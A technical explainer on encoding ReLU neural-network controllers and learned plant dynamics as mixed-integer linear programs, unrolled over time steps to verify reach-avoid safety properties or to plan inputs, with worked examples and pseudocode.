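# Mixed-integer linear programming encodings of ReLU controllers and learned dynamics over many time steps

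## The closed loop, the learned plant model and the solver

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a physical system, called the plant, and picks an input for it, such as the torque of a motor or the opening of a valve. The plant's response determines the next measurement. In some systems the controller is a neural network, and a second network, trained on recorded data, may model the plant. The most common building block of such networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). When both networks use ReLUs, an engineer can write the behavior of the loop over a fixed number of time steps as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, here 0 or 1. A solver can then prove that no trajectory of the modeled system reaches a bad state, or produce one that does. Without the controller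 network, the same constraints can be used to find the best inputs for the learned plant model.

### The loop and its unrolling

Time advances in steps. At step t the plant has a state x_t, a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds, and receives a control input u_t, a list of m numbers. The controller network π and the dynamics network g close the loop:

u_t = π(x_t)

x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t)

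For a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, the state is the angle and the angular velocity, and the input is a torque. The controller has no memory, so the same state always produces the same input.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x_{t+1} = F(x_t), where F(x) = g(x, π(x)) depends only on the current state. After T steps the state is F applied T times to x_0. F is itself a ReLU network, and each copy's output is the next copy's input, so T steps of the loop form one feedforward network, T times as deep as F, with the same weights in every copy. This construction is called unrolling, and T is the horizon. The dynamics network takes x_t as well as u_t as input, so the unrolled network must also carry x_t unchanged alongside the controller's layers. ReLUs can do this because any number z equals max(0, z) − max(0, −z). A MILP doesn't need these extra ReLUs, because the constraints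 for g can refer to the variable x_t directly.

In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018) unrolled a loop of this kind for a plant with three state variables and cubic terms in its equations. Their dynamics network has four inputs (three for the state, one for the control), three outputs and a single hidden layer of 300 neurons. Their controller network has five hidden layers, so each time step adds six hidden layers and ten steps make a network sixty hidden layers deep.

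An alternative method works one step at a time. It computes a box that contains every state after the first step, uses that box as the new starting set, and repeats. The box also contains states that no trajectory visits. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes how this conservatism compounds over time, since any slack in the controller's outputs feeds into its inputs at the next step. In the unrolled program, by contrast, x_3 is a single variable shared by the step that produces it and the step that uses it, so every solution is one consistent trajectory.

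### Why the plant is a network

For some plants, nobody has good equations. *Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models* (Say, Wu et al., 2017) gives the example of a reservoir, where water loss depends in a complicated way on volume, the shape of the bed and the weather. Another example is a heated building, where the heat flow between rooms is nearly impossible to work out from the architect's drawings. But sensor readings from such systems are often cheap and plentiful. In robotics, *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu et al., 2024) uses learned models to plan for pushed objects, ropes and piles of objects, whose motion is hard to predict because of contact.

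The advantage of a network over a linear model varies widely between plants. Say and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from each of three simulated plants, trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest. For the reservoirs, one hidden layer of ReLUs cut the mean squared error from the linear model's 46.5 to about 0.34. For a vehicle that slips more near the center of its map, two hidden layers cut the error from 0.030 to 0.002. For heating, one hidden layer barely helped (0.00071 to 0.00052), and adding a second raised the error to 0.075, far worse than the linear model's. A bigger network therefore doesn't always model the plant better, and it requires more computation from the solver.

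A second reason to train a network applies even when the physics is known exactly. The equations of a pendulum contain a sine, which a MILP cannot express directly because its constraints must be linear. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) therefore trained ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine terms and left the linear terms unchanged. In both cases the solver analyzes g rather than the plant itself, and the difference between the two can grow over the horizon.

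### Why ReLU: piecewise-linear maps

A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. The number before this test is the neuron's pre-activation. Such a function consists of two linear pieces joined at a crease. Adding continuous piecewise-linear functions together, or feeding one into another, gives a continuous piecewise-linear function again. It follows, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains, that every ReLU network belongs to this class, and so does every unrolled loop of ReLU networks. (Strictly the pieces are affine, since they include a constant term.)

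Each piece comes from a pattern of active and inactive neurons. Once we fix whether each neuron's pre-activation is positive, the max operations drop out and the network computes a matrix times the input, plus a constant vector. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, call the set of inputs that share a pattern a linear region, and each such region is a polyhedron. Some patterns never occur. For example, three neurons that read two inputs correspond to three lines in a plane, which divide it into at most seven regions, although three on-off choices allow eight patterns.

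One of their examples is already close to a feedback loop. Four neurons form a zigzag function F that maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself in four straight segments, each of which spans the full output range. Applying F to its own output gives a function with 16 segments, and L applications give 4^L. If each application is a time step, a system with only four neurons per step has more than a million pieces after ten steps.

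A realistic loop has too many pieces to inspect one by one, so a MILP describes them indirectly. For each neuron whose sign at a given step is not certain in advance, it uses a binary variable to record whether the neuron is active and a few linear inequalities to tie that variable to the neuron's output. The zigzag over ten steps needs at most 40 binary variables. In general, the program grows in proportion to T, while the number of pieces may grow exponentially, and the solver may still have to search exponentially many cases.

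### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

In general form, a MILP asks for the maximum of aᵀx + bᵀw subject to Ax + Bw ≤ c, where the entries of x are real numbers and those of w are integers. Without w this is an ordinary linear program, and algorithms can solve linear programs efficiently even when they are large. With w the problem is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Practical solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX nonetheless do well on many instances. Their core method is branch and bound, and two binary variables are enough to show it:

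maximize 5a + 4b, subject to 3a + 2b ≤ 4, with a and b each 0 or 1.

The solver first lets a and b take any value between 0 and 1, which is called the linear relaxation. The best solution is then a = 2/3, b = 1, with an objective value of 7⅓. This solution isn't allowed in the original problem, where a must be 0 or 1. But relaxing the problem only adds candidates, so no allowed solution can have a value above 7⅓.

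Next the solver branches on a. With a = 1, the constraint becomes 2b ≤ 1, and the relaxation gives b = 1/2 and a value of 7. Since b is still fractional, the solver branches on b. Setting b = 1 violates the constraint, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. Setting b = 0 gives a feasible solution with value 5, the best so far. In the other branch, a = 0, the relaxation has value 4, so no solution there can beat 5 and the solver discards the branch. No open branches remain, so a = 1, b = 0 is proven optimal.

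Listing all four combinations in the example would have been as quick as branching. But 200 binary variables have 2^200 combinations, and discarding a branch after fixing ten of the variables eliminates 2^190 combinations at once. Solvers can discard branches more often when the relaxation's value is closer to the true one, so they also add cuts, which are inequalities that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any feasible integer solution. In the example, a and b can never both be 1, so a + b ≤ 1 is a valid cut. With this cut, the first relaxation returns a = 1, b = 0, and no branching is needed.

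Some programs have no objective, and the solver only has to determine whether a legal solution exists. The search is the same, except that a branch closes when its relaxation has no solution. If every branch closes this way, the solver has proved that no legal solution exists.

### Two questions for one set of constraints

The safety question is whether the loop can go from a given set of starting states to a set of unsafe states within a horizon of T steps. The only free choice is x_0, because the two networks determine everything after it. Linear inequalities describe the two sets, so each can be a box or another polyhedron. Any solution the solver finds is a complete trajectory that an engineer can replay from a permitted start to an unsafe state. If the solver proves that no such trajectory exists for any step up to T, the modeled loop is safe over the horizon. The reach-avoid property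 adds a target set. Every trajectory must enter it within T steps and stay out of the unsafe set until then. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which trajectories must avoid the unsafe states at every step of the horizon, even after reaching the target.

The second question drops the controller. The current state x_0 is now known, the inputs u_0 to u_{T−1} are free within their limits, and the solver looks for the inputs that minimize a total cost:

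minimize Σ c(x_t, u_t), subject to x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t).

That makes mT unknown inputs in place of n unknown starting values. The objective must fit the linear format too, but it can include absolute values because they are piecewise linear. Say and colleagues, for instance, penalize the absolute distance between a reservoir's level and the desired one. After the plant carries out the first input, their planner observes the new state and optimizes again over the remaining steps. Model predictive control (MPC) works similarly, except that its horizon usually moves forward at each step.

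Shen and colleagues point out that verification requires a sound bound, whereas planning requires an actual sequence of good actions. This difference matters most when the solver runs out of time. A planner can still apply the best inputs found so far, but a safety check that has found no counterexample is inconclusive.

### Origins

Groups working in parallel first encoded single networks. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, computed how much input disturbance a classifier tolerates. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, checked whether a network can produce a given output, and tried the method on a trained controller for a pole balanced on a cart. In under a second the solver found a state, with the cart near the left end of its track and moving further left, in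 which the network's output was to push the cart the wrong way. The encoding left out the plant, so it could not show whether the pole would then fall. In the same year Say and colleagues encoded a learned plant without a controller, one copy per time step, and used it for planning. In 2018 Akintunde and colleagues linked n copies of the controller network and of the network modelling its environment in one MILP. They proved that the program has a solution exactly when some permitted start leads to the target set in n steps, and that this decision problem is NP-complete. Dutta and colleagues independently unrolled their loops at about the same time. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) later used a mixed-integer encoding to choose inputs that keep a learned model inside a safe set.

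Size has been the main obstacle since. Akinwande and colleagues state that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, say this is partly because such methods can make little use of graphics processors. Both groups keep branch and bound but replace the linear programs inside it with bounds that take less computation, which a graphics processor can compute for many branches at once. Akinwande and colleagues also keep the unrolled loop, as a single graph from the first state to the last.

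## Encoding one neuron, then every neuron at every step

In an unrolled loop of ReLU networks, linear constraints can directly express every operation except the max inside each hidden neuron. Four inequalities and a binary variable encode this max for one neuron. The rest of the program repeats this encoding for every neuron at every time step and connects the copies.

### One neuron

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation and a = max(0, z) its output. The inequalities a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 keep a from being too small, but nothing yet keeps it from being too large: when z = 1, a = 100 satisfies both. The missing upper limit should be 0 when the neuron is inactive and z when it is active. A binary variable s can switch between these limits if we know two numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u. (This u is a bound. Control inputs always carry a time index, as in u_t.) For l < 0 < u, the constraints are:

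a ≥ z

a ≥ 0

a ≤ u·s

a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

With s = 1, the last line becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and since a ≥ 0, it requires z ≥ 0. The third line becomes a ≤ u, which excludes nothing because z never exceeds u. With s = 0, the third line becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last line becomes a ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z − l is never negative. The neuron is therefore active when s = 1 and inactive when s = 0, and a = max(0, z) in both cases. If z = 0, either value of s works and a = 0.

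Constants such as l and u, which are large enough to switch a constraint off, are called big-M constants. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses these four inequalities, with separate bounds for each neuron. Akintunde and colleagues instead replace both u and −l with a single number M, larger than any pre-activation can be in magnitude. Their binary variable is also reversed, with 0 for active. Both versions are correct, but larger constants make the solver's search harder, so *OVERT* (2021), a verification method for neural controllers of nonlinear plants, uses the tighter form.

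*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) reaches the same constraints by splitting the pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, z = a − r, with a ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0. The split isn't unique, since z = 1 allows a = 1 and r = 0 but also a = 3 and r = 2, so the encoding has to force one of the two parts to be zero. Minimizing a + r would do that, but it would also favor inputs that make pre-activations small, which is unrelated to the engineer's question. A binary variable s forces one part to zero without changing the objective. In the notation used here, s = 1 requires r ≤ 0 and s = 0 requires a ≤ 0. Solvers accept these if-then rules directly, as indicator constraints, and may convert them to r ≤ −l(1 − s) and a ≤ u·s. Replacing r by a − z then gives the four inequalities above.

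Some neurons, called stable, need no binary variable. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive for every allowed input and a = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and a = z. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) includes an example of a neuron that adds two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The sum can't be negative, so the program can use it directly, without the max.

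### From one neuron to T linked copies

A layer computes its pre-activations from the previous layer's outputs a as z = Wa + b. The weights W and biases b are fixed after training, so these equations are linear. Each hidden neuron also adds its own four inequalities and its own binary variable s. The output layer of a controller or dynamics network usually has no ReLU, so it adds only equations.

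To encode one time step, we write the controller's constraints with x_t as input and u_t as output, and then the dynamics network's constraints with x_t and u_t as inputs and x_{t+1} as output. The next step uses the same variable x_{t+1} as its input. In pseudocode, with lo and hi for the bounds l and u:

```
build(T):
    add the linear constraints of the starting set on x[0]
    for t = 0, ..., T-1:
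        u[t]   = encode(controller, x[t])
        x[t+1] = encode(dynamics, (x[t], u[t]))
    add the linear constraints of the target set on x[T]

encode(network, input):
    a = input
    for each hidden layer (W, b):
        for each neuron j in the layer:
            z = W[j]·a + b[j]
            get valid bounds lo ≤ z ≤ hi for this step
            if hi ≤ 0:        out[j] = 0
            else if lo ≥ 0:   out[j] = z
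            else:
                create a new real variable out[j]
                create a new binary variable s
                add out[j] ≥ z
                add out[j] ≥ 0
                add out[j] ≤ hi·s
                add out[j] ≤ z - lo·(1 - s)
        a = out
    return W_last·a + b_last
```

Methods for finding the bounds differ greatly in how much computation they need and how tight their bounds are, but any valid bounds are enough here. For a safety check, the target set is the set of unsafe states. Hosseini and colleagues write the same construction recursively, forming the program for t steps by adding one new copy to the program for t − 1 steps. Their controllers also have memory, which becomes another list of variables that each step passes to the next, alongside the state.

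### A running example

A loop with one state variable and two neurons is small enough to write out in full:

u_t = −ReLU(x_t)

x_{t+1} = ReLU(x_t + u_t + 0.5) − 0.5

The controller outputs −x_t when the state x_t is positive and 0 otherwise. The next state is the sum of the current state and this input, or −0.5 if the sum is lower. A nonnegative x_t is therefore followed by 0, and a negative x_t by the larger of x_t and −0.5. The starting set is −1 ≤ x_0 ≤ 2 and the horizon is T = 2.

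Write p_t and s_t for the output and binary of the controller's neuron, and q_t and r_t for those of the dynamics neuron, whose pre-activation is z_t. The bounds below come from adding up the extremes of each term. For instance, x_0 lies between −1 and 2 and u_0 between −2 and 0, so z_0 = x_0 + u_0 + 0.5 lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The whole program is:

Starting set: −1 ≤ x_0 ≤ 2

Controller, step 0: p_0 ≥ x_0, p_0 ≥ 0, p_0 ≤ 2s_0, p_0 ≤ x_0 + 1(1 − s_0), u_0 = −p_0

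Dynamics, step 0: z_0 = x_0 + u_0 + 0.5, q_0 ≥ z_0, q_0 ≥ 0, q_0 ≤ 2.5r_0, q_0 ≤ z_0 + 2.5(1 − r_0), x_1 = q_0 − 0.5

Controller, step 1: p_1 ≥ x_1, p_1 ≥ 0, p_1 ≤ 2s_1, p_1 ≤ x_1 + 0.5(1 − s_1), u_1 = −p_1

Dynamics, step 1: z_1 = x_1 + u_1 + 0.5, q_1 ≥ z_1, q_1 ≥ 0, q_1 ≤ 2.5r_1, q_1 ≤ z_1 + 2(1 − r_1), x_2 = q_1 − 0.5

Binaries: s_0, r_0, s_1 and r_1 are each 0 or 1

The two steps have different constants because x_1 can't be less than −0.5, while x_0 can be as low as −1.

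If x_0 = 2, then p_0 ≥ 2, which rules out s_0 = 0 because s_0 = 0 would require p_0 ≤ 0. With s_0 = 1, the upper limit on p_0 is also 2, so p_0 = 2 and u_0 = −2. This gives z_0 = 0.5, and by the same reasoning r_0 = 1, q_0 = 0.5 and x_1 = 0. At step 1, the controller's pre-activation is 0, so s_1 can take either value, and p_1 = 0 in both cases. Then z_1 = 0.5, r_1 = 1, q_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.

When x_0 = −1, setting s_0 = 1 would require p_0 ≤ −1, which contradicts p_0 ≥ 0, so s_0 = 0 and p_0 = 0. This gives u_0 = 0 and z_0 = −0.5. The dynamics neuron is also inactive, so r_0 = 0, q_0 = 0 and x_1 = −0.5. At step 1 the state is still negative, so s_1 = 0, p_1 = 0 and u_1 = 0. Because z_1 = 0, r_1 can be 0 or 1, and either value gives q_1 = 0 and x_2 = −0.5.

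In both traces, the choice of x_0 determines every other variable except the binary of any neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero. Fischetti and Jo observe this for single networks. They also note that running the network on any allowed input gives a feasible solution. A target set can exclude that solution. Fixing the binaries first can make the problem infeasible. In the example, s_0 = 1 with r_0 = 0 is impossible, because an active controller neuron makes z_0 equal to 0.5. Only seven of the 16 combinations of the four binaries have any solution, and some of those seven allow only one starting state.

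### Why the program is exact

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the linked program for n steps has a solution exactly when some starting state leads to the target set in n steps. They assume that linear constraints describe the sets of starting and target states, and that linear and binary constraints describe the plant model, as they do for a ReLU dynamics network.

For the first, suppose a starting state reaches the target after n steps. Running the networks in the loop from that state gives every real variable its value, and each binary is 1 if its neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Each neuron then satisfies its four inequalities, the copies agree on the states they share, and the last state satisfies the target constraints.

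The other direction starts from a solution of the program, whose x_0 lies in the starting set. For each neuron in the controller's first layer, the four inequalities allow only one output, max(0, z). The second layer therefore receives the correct inputs, and the same argument applies to it and each later layer, so u_0 = π(x_0). The dynamics network likewise gives x_1 = g(x_0, u_0), and repeating this for each step shows that x_n is the state the loop reaches from x_0. The target constraints ensure that x_n lies in the target set.

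Both values of s lead to a = max(0, z) even if l and u are wrong, so every solution is still a trajectory of the modeled loop. But the first direction, that every trajectory is a solution, needs valid bounds. Suppose u = 2 for a neuron whose pre-activation can reach 3. At z = 3, s = 1 requires a to be both 3 and at most 2, while s = 0 requires a to be 0 and at least 3. No solution remains for that input, so the program silently excludes every trajectory that passes through it. If an excluded trajectory is unsafe, the solver could report a false safety proof.

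Little in the argument is specific to ReLU. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, call a function MILP-representable if linear constraints, with extra real and binary variables, can be satisfied for exactly the correct input-output pairs. They prove that composing two such functions gives another by combining both sets of constraints and treating the first function's output, which is the second's input, as another extra variable. Linking T steps repeats this composition.

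The controller therefore need not be a neural network. Schwan and colleagues' examples of MILP-representable functions include other piecewise-linear functions and some model predictive controllers, those that compute the control input by solving a quadratic program that depends on the state. Either kind could replace π in the loop without changing the rest of the program. A MILP also represents the network and the plant in the same mathematical form. Some other verification tools analyze them separately, each in its own form. Akinwande and colleagues point out that this makes the network easier to handle but requires the tool to reason across the two forms.

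### How large the program gets

If the controller has N_π hidden neurons and the dynamics network has N_g, the program has at most

(N_π + N_g) · T

binary variables, and fewer if some neurons are stable. It has the same number of real variables for the neurons' outputs, plus n(T + 1) for the states and mT for the control inputs, and four inequalities per unstable neuron per step. Equations between variables add to the count, though a solver can often substitute them away. In the running example, (1 + 1) · 2 gives the four binaries.

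The pendulum program of Akintunde and colleagues has about 1,214 constraints, 727 real variables and 246 binary variables per step. At eight steps, the longest horizon they report, it has 1,968 binary variables.

Since every copy of a network has the same weights, it's tempting to let the copies share their binaries as well, which would keep the number of binaries at N_π + N_g for any horizon. That would be a mistake. The weights are constants, but a binary records whether the neuron is active at one particular state, and the state changes from step to step. Suppose the controller in the running example pushed twice as hard, with u_t = −2ReLU(x_t). From x_0 = 0.2 the loop would move to x_1 = −0.2. The controller's neuron is active at the first state and inactive at the second, so s_0 must be 1 and s_1 must be 0. With a single shared binary, the program would have no solution for this start,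 although the trajectory exists. (In the running example as defined, sharing happens to exclude nothing.)

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) therefore creates new auxiliary variables for every copy of the network. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2019) does the same when encoding a dynamics network for planning. Its constraints index each neuron's output and binary variable by time step and use the same weights at every step.

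### Skip connections, clipped inputs and discrete actions

Real loops often contain parts that a plain stack of ReLU layers lacks, such as skip connections, which pass a value around one or more layers. The loop itself does this with the state at every step, and *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) compares the unrolled loop to a ResNet, an image-recognition architecture built around skip connections. Wu and colleagues also use them inside the dynamics network, where each layer receives the state, the control input and the outputs of all earlier layers. Parts of the plant that behave linearly can then bypass the hidden layers. In the MILP, a skip connection only adds a linear term to a pre-activation, so it needs no binary variable of its own.

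Actuators have limits, and a controller's output may have to be clipped to a range. Schwan and colleagues write this with two ReLUs. For a motor that can deliver a torque between −2 and 2, as in the pendulum task, a requested torque v becomes

2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(v + 2)).

A request of 5 gives 2 − ReLU(4 − 7) = 2, a request of −3 gives 2 − ReLU(4 − 0) = −2, and a request of 1 stays unchanged. Clipping adds at most two binary variables per control input per step.

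Max-pooling layers, common in networks that process images, output the largest of several values, y = max(v_1, …, v_k). Tjeng and colleagues give each value a selector binary d_i, require that the selectors sum to 1, and add for each i

y ≥ v_i

y ≤ v_i + (1 − d_i)(U_i − l_i),

where l_i is a lower bound on v_i and U_i is the largest upper bound among the other values. If d_i = 1, y equals v_i, which must then be the maximum. If d_i = 0, the second line excludes nothing. A value whose upper bound is no greater than some other value's lower bound can't change the maximum, so it can be left out along with its selector. For two values there is a cheaper form, v_1 + ReLU(v_2 − v_1), with only one binary. *OVERT* needs max and min for the plant rather than for the network, because it encloses smooth equations of motion between piecewise-linear bounds.

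Selectors can also encode controllers that choose from a list of actions. In Hosseini and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the controller can fire one of three engines or do nothing. A network trained for such a task typically outputs one score per action, and the loop carries out the action with the highest score (the argmax). Only that action's selector equals 1. If action i applies the input c_i, then u_t = d_1c_1 + … + d_kc_k, which is linear because the c_i are constants. The dynamics network can also take the selectors directly as inputs. In the 2021 paper, Akintunde and colleagues represent the four directions in a grid world this way, each as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

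Checking a single decision can be simpler. To find out whether action 2 ever gets the highest score in some region of states, the program only has to require that score 2 be at least as large as every other score. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes these action-ranking constraints, which need no selectors and no model of the plant. A check over several steps does need selectors, because each choice changes the next state and the program has to cover all the possible choices.

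The encoding of argmax is inexact when two scores are equal. The software that runs the controller picks one of the tied actions by a fixed rule, but the constraints allow either, because excluding the other would take a strict inequality, which a MILP cannot express. The MILP may therefore include a few trajectories that the deployed controller would never follow. A safety proof remains valid because it covers these extra trajectories as well as the real ones, but an engineer should replay any counterexample that passes through a tie on the deployed controller.

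## Checking reach-avoid properties over a fixed horizon

The constraints of an unrolled loop describe all of its trajectories. To check a property, an engineer adds constraints that only a trajectory violating the property can satisfy, then has the solver look for a solution. Although the property covers infinitely many starting states, a single one that leads to a violation is enough to refute it.

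If the program is infeasible, the property holds for the modeled loop. Any solution is a complete trajectory that violates the property. If the solver reaches its time limit before either result, the property remains undecided, because one of the open branches could still contain a violation.

Refuting a safety property is easier in principle than proving it. A violating trajectory is short and quick to check, but nobody knows an equally short certificate that works for every safe loop. Akintunde and colleagues showed in 2020 that checking safety over a fixed horizon is coNP-complete.

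### Staying out of the unsafe set

Suppose the unsafe states are those with Hx ≤ h, for a fixed matrix H and vector h. To check step t, we build the program with t copies of the loop and add Hx_t ≤ h. The loop is safe over the horizon if the programs for t = 0, 1, …, T are all infeasible. If we solve them in this order, we start with the smallest programs, and the first counterexample we find is the shortest. If the program for step 7 times out, the proofs for steps 0 to 6 are still valid.

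An unsafe set made of several polyhedra, such as "the pole leans too far left or too far right", needs a separate program for each polyhedron. The unsafe set can also differ from step to step, as in Akinwande and colleagues' definition. This suits a moving obstacle and changes only the numbers in H and h.

In the running example, let the unsafe states be x ≥ 1. Some starting states are unsafe, so the check fails at step 0, but we can still check whether the state can be unsafe at step 1 or 2. Since x_1 = q_0 − 0.5, an unsafe x_1 requires q_0 ≥ 1.5. The controller's constraint p_0 ≥ x_0 keeps z_0 = x_0 − p_0 + 0.5 at or below 0.5. The linear relaxation still has a solution at r_0 = 0.6, where both upper limits on q_0 equal 1.5, so the solver branches on r_0. If r_0 = 0, then q_0 = 0, and if r_0 = 1, then q_0 ≤ z_0 ≤ 0.5. Both branches are infeasible, which proves that x_1 ≥ 1 is unreachable.

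Step 2 is easier. Again z_1 is at most 0.5, but one of the big-M constants is smaller (2 instead of 2.5), and the two upper limits on q_1 together keep it to at most about 1.39. The relaxation is infeasible, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

A single program can also cover all the steps. It contains T copies of the loop and a selector binary d_t for each step, with

d_0 + d_1 + … + d_T = 1

Hx_t ≤ h + M(1 − d_t) for each t,

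where M is large enough to switch the second line off when d_t = 0. The solver now chooses the step at which the violation happens. This is tidier, but the relaxation can give every selector a fractional value and so satisfy all the unsafe-set constraints loosely.

Akintunde and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much this kind of merging can slow down solving. They tested VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine ReLU networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. At each step the pilot may respond with one of three accelerations, so k steps can unfold in 3^k ways. The researchers compared a single program, in which binaries choose among these ways, with 3^k separate programs. In one test the aircraft descends at 19.5 feet per second toward an intruder about 130 feet below. For three steps,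 both methods took under 30 seconds. For four steps, the separate programs took 110 seconds in total when solved one after another, while the single program had not finished after two hours. The evidence is indirect because the binaries in this test select the pilot's response rather than the time step, but they switch whole groups of constraints in the same way.

In the same experiments, when the initial descent rate was 22.5 feet per second, the solver returned a counterexample trajectory in which the system advises climbing at every step, but the descent slows too late. After three seconds the aircraft is 97.7 feet above the intruder, inside the 100-foot limit. It later leaves the unsafe band, so checking only the last step of the horizon could miss the violation.

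### Reaching the target

Reaching a target is harder to check one step at a time. One trajectory may enter the target at step 2 and leave it before a slower one arrives at step 5. Every trajectory can then reach the target without all of them being inside it at the same step. The negated property has to cover the whole horizon at once, because a counterexample is a trajectory that misses the target at every step from 0 to T.

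Let the target be the set of states with g_iᵀx ≤ k_i for i = 1, …, f, one inequality per face. A state is outside if it violates at least one of these, and it doesn't matter which. The program therefore needs a binary e_{t,i} for every step and face:

g_iᵀx_t ≥ k_i + ε − M(1 − e_{t,i})

e_{t,1} + e_{t,2} + … + e_{t,f} ≥ 1

If e_{t,i} = 1, the state at step t lies beyond face i. The second line requires this for at least one face at each step. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the property adds 2n(T + 1) binary variables to those used for the neurons. If the program is infeasible, every trajectory enters the target by step T.

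The small positive number ε is needed because missing the target means g_iᵀx > k_i, and a MILP cannot express a strict inequality. In the running example, take the target [−0.5, 0] and the claim that every start is in it at step 1. Without a margin, the constraints for a miss are x_1 ≥ 0 or x_1 ≤ −0.5. The solver returns x_0 = 2, which leads to x_1 = 0, but this is a false alarm because 0 is in the target. With ε = 0.001, the constraints become x_1 ≥ 0.001 or x_1 ≤ −0.501. The first is impossible because q_0 is at most 0.5, and the second because q_0 is never negative.

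Because the margin is 0.001, this proves only that every start lands within 0.001 of the target. Akintunde and colleagues state their requirements with strict inequalities, so that the negations are non-strict and need no margin. They suggest replacing a requirement e ≥ c with e > c − ε, and accept that the check is then no longer complete. Another option is to maximize and minimize x_1 over all starts. The maximum is 0 and the minimum is −0.5, so every trajectory is in [−0.5, 0] at step 1, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

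### Reach and avoid in the right order

The reach-avoid property requires the loop to stay out of the unsafe set only until it reaches the target. A trajectory can violate it in two ways. It can miss the target at all steps from 0 to T, or it can be in the unsafe set at some step t without having entered the target at any step up to and including t. The second case gives one program for each t from 0 to T − 1:

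x_0, x_1, …, x_t all miss the target, and Hx_t ≤ h.

Step t = T needs no separate program because a trajectory that has missed the target through step T is already a counterexample of the first type. The property holds if all T + 1 programs are infeasible.

Leaving out the constraints on x_0 to x_t would change the property, because the solver would then also return trajectories that reach the target safely and enter the unsafe set afterwards. An engineer wants those trajectories returned under a stricter specification, in which the loop must stay safe over the whole horizon. In that case, reaching the target and avoiding the unsafe set can be checked separately.

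The selector version needs only a small change. Let d_t = 1 for t < T mean that the trajectory is unsafe at step t, and let d_T = 1 mean that it never arrives. The selectors still sum to 1, and for each step j the face binaries must satisfy

e_{j,1} + … + e_{j,f} ≥ d_j + d_{j+1} + … + d_T.

The right side is 1 up to the selected step and 0 afterwards, so the trajectory only has to stay outside the target until the violation.

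With the target [−0.5, 0] and the unsafe set x ≥ 1, the running example fails at step 0 because the start x_0 = 1.5 is unsafe and not yet in the target. If we restrict the starting set to −1 ≤ x_0 ≤ 0.9, the property holds with T = 1.

### Bounding the reachable set

An engineer may want to know where the loop can be after t steps without having a particular unsafe set in mind. For each direction v, the solver maximizes vᵀx_t over all trajectories, and the optimum m gives the valid inequality vᵀx_t ≤ m. Maximizing and minimizing each of the n state variables gives the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the reachable set, which requires solving 2n programs. Bounds in additional directions can cut off corners of the box that the loop cannot reach.

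Each of these inequalities is as tight as possible because some trajectory attains it. The box can still contain states that no trajectory reaches. For example, an L-shaped reachable set leaves much of its bounding box empty. With a single state variable, the box is exact because a continuous loop maps an interval to an interval. If the unsafe set overlaps the box, the loop may still be safe, so the exact check with Hx_t ≤ h is needed.

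A property that is a single inequality vᵀx_t ≤ k can be checked with one maximization, by comparing the maximum of vᵀx_t with k, as Hosseini and colleagues do. The solver can sometimes settle the property before it finds the maximum. Branch and bound keeps an upper bound on the maximum, and the property is proved once this bound drops to k or below. Any feasible solution with a value above k refutes the property.

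Directional bounds can also be computed backward in time. In *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) require x_{t+1} to lie in a given set, then minimize and maximize each coordinate of x_t. The resulting box contains every state from which the loop can enter the set in one step. If the set is unsafe, any state outside the box is safe for at least one step. If the set is a target, the box is less useful because it may include states that miss the target. They therefore propose shrinking the box until every state in it provably moves into the target. The paper gives no experimental results yet.

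### Disturbances as free variables

Wind, friction and sensor noise can push a plant away from its predicted next state. To include them, we add a disturbance w_t to each step,

x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t) + w_t,

and let w_t take any value in a box or other polyhedron. This adds n real variables per step and no binaries. The solver can now choose the disturbances as well as the start, so an infeasible program proves the property for every disturbance sequence within the limits. A counterexample consists of a start and a sequence w_0, w_1, …, and replaying it requires both.

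Suppose the disturbance w_t in the running example lies between −0.1 and 0.1. At steps 1 and 2 the state now ranges over [−0.6, 0.1], so x ≥ 1 remains unreachable. But the loop is no longer guaranteed to enter [−0.5, 0], because from x_0 = 2 a disturbance of 0.1 at each step keeps the state at 0.1.

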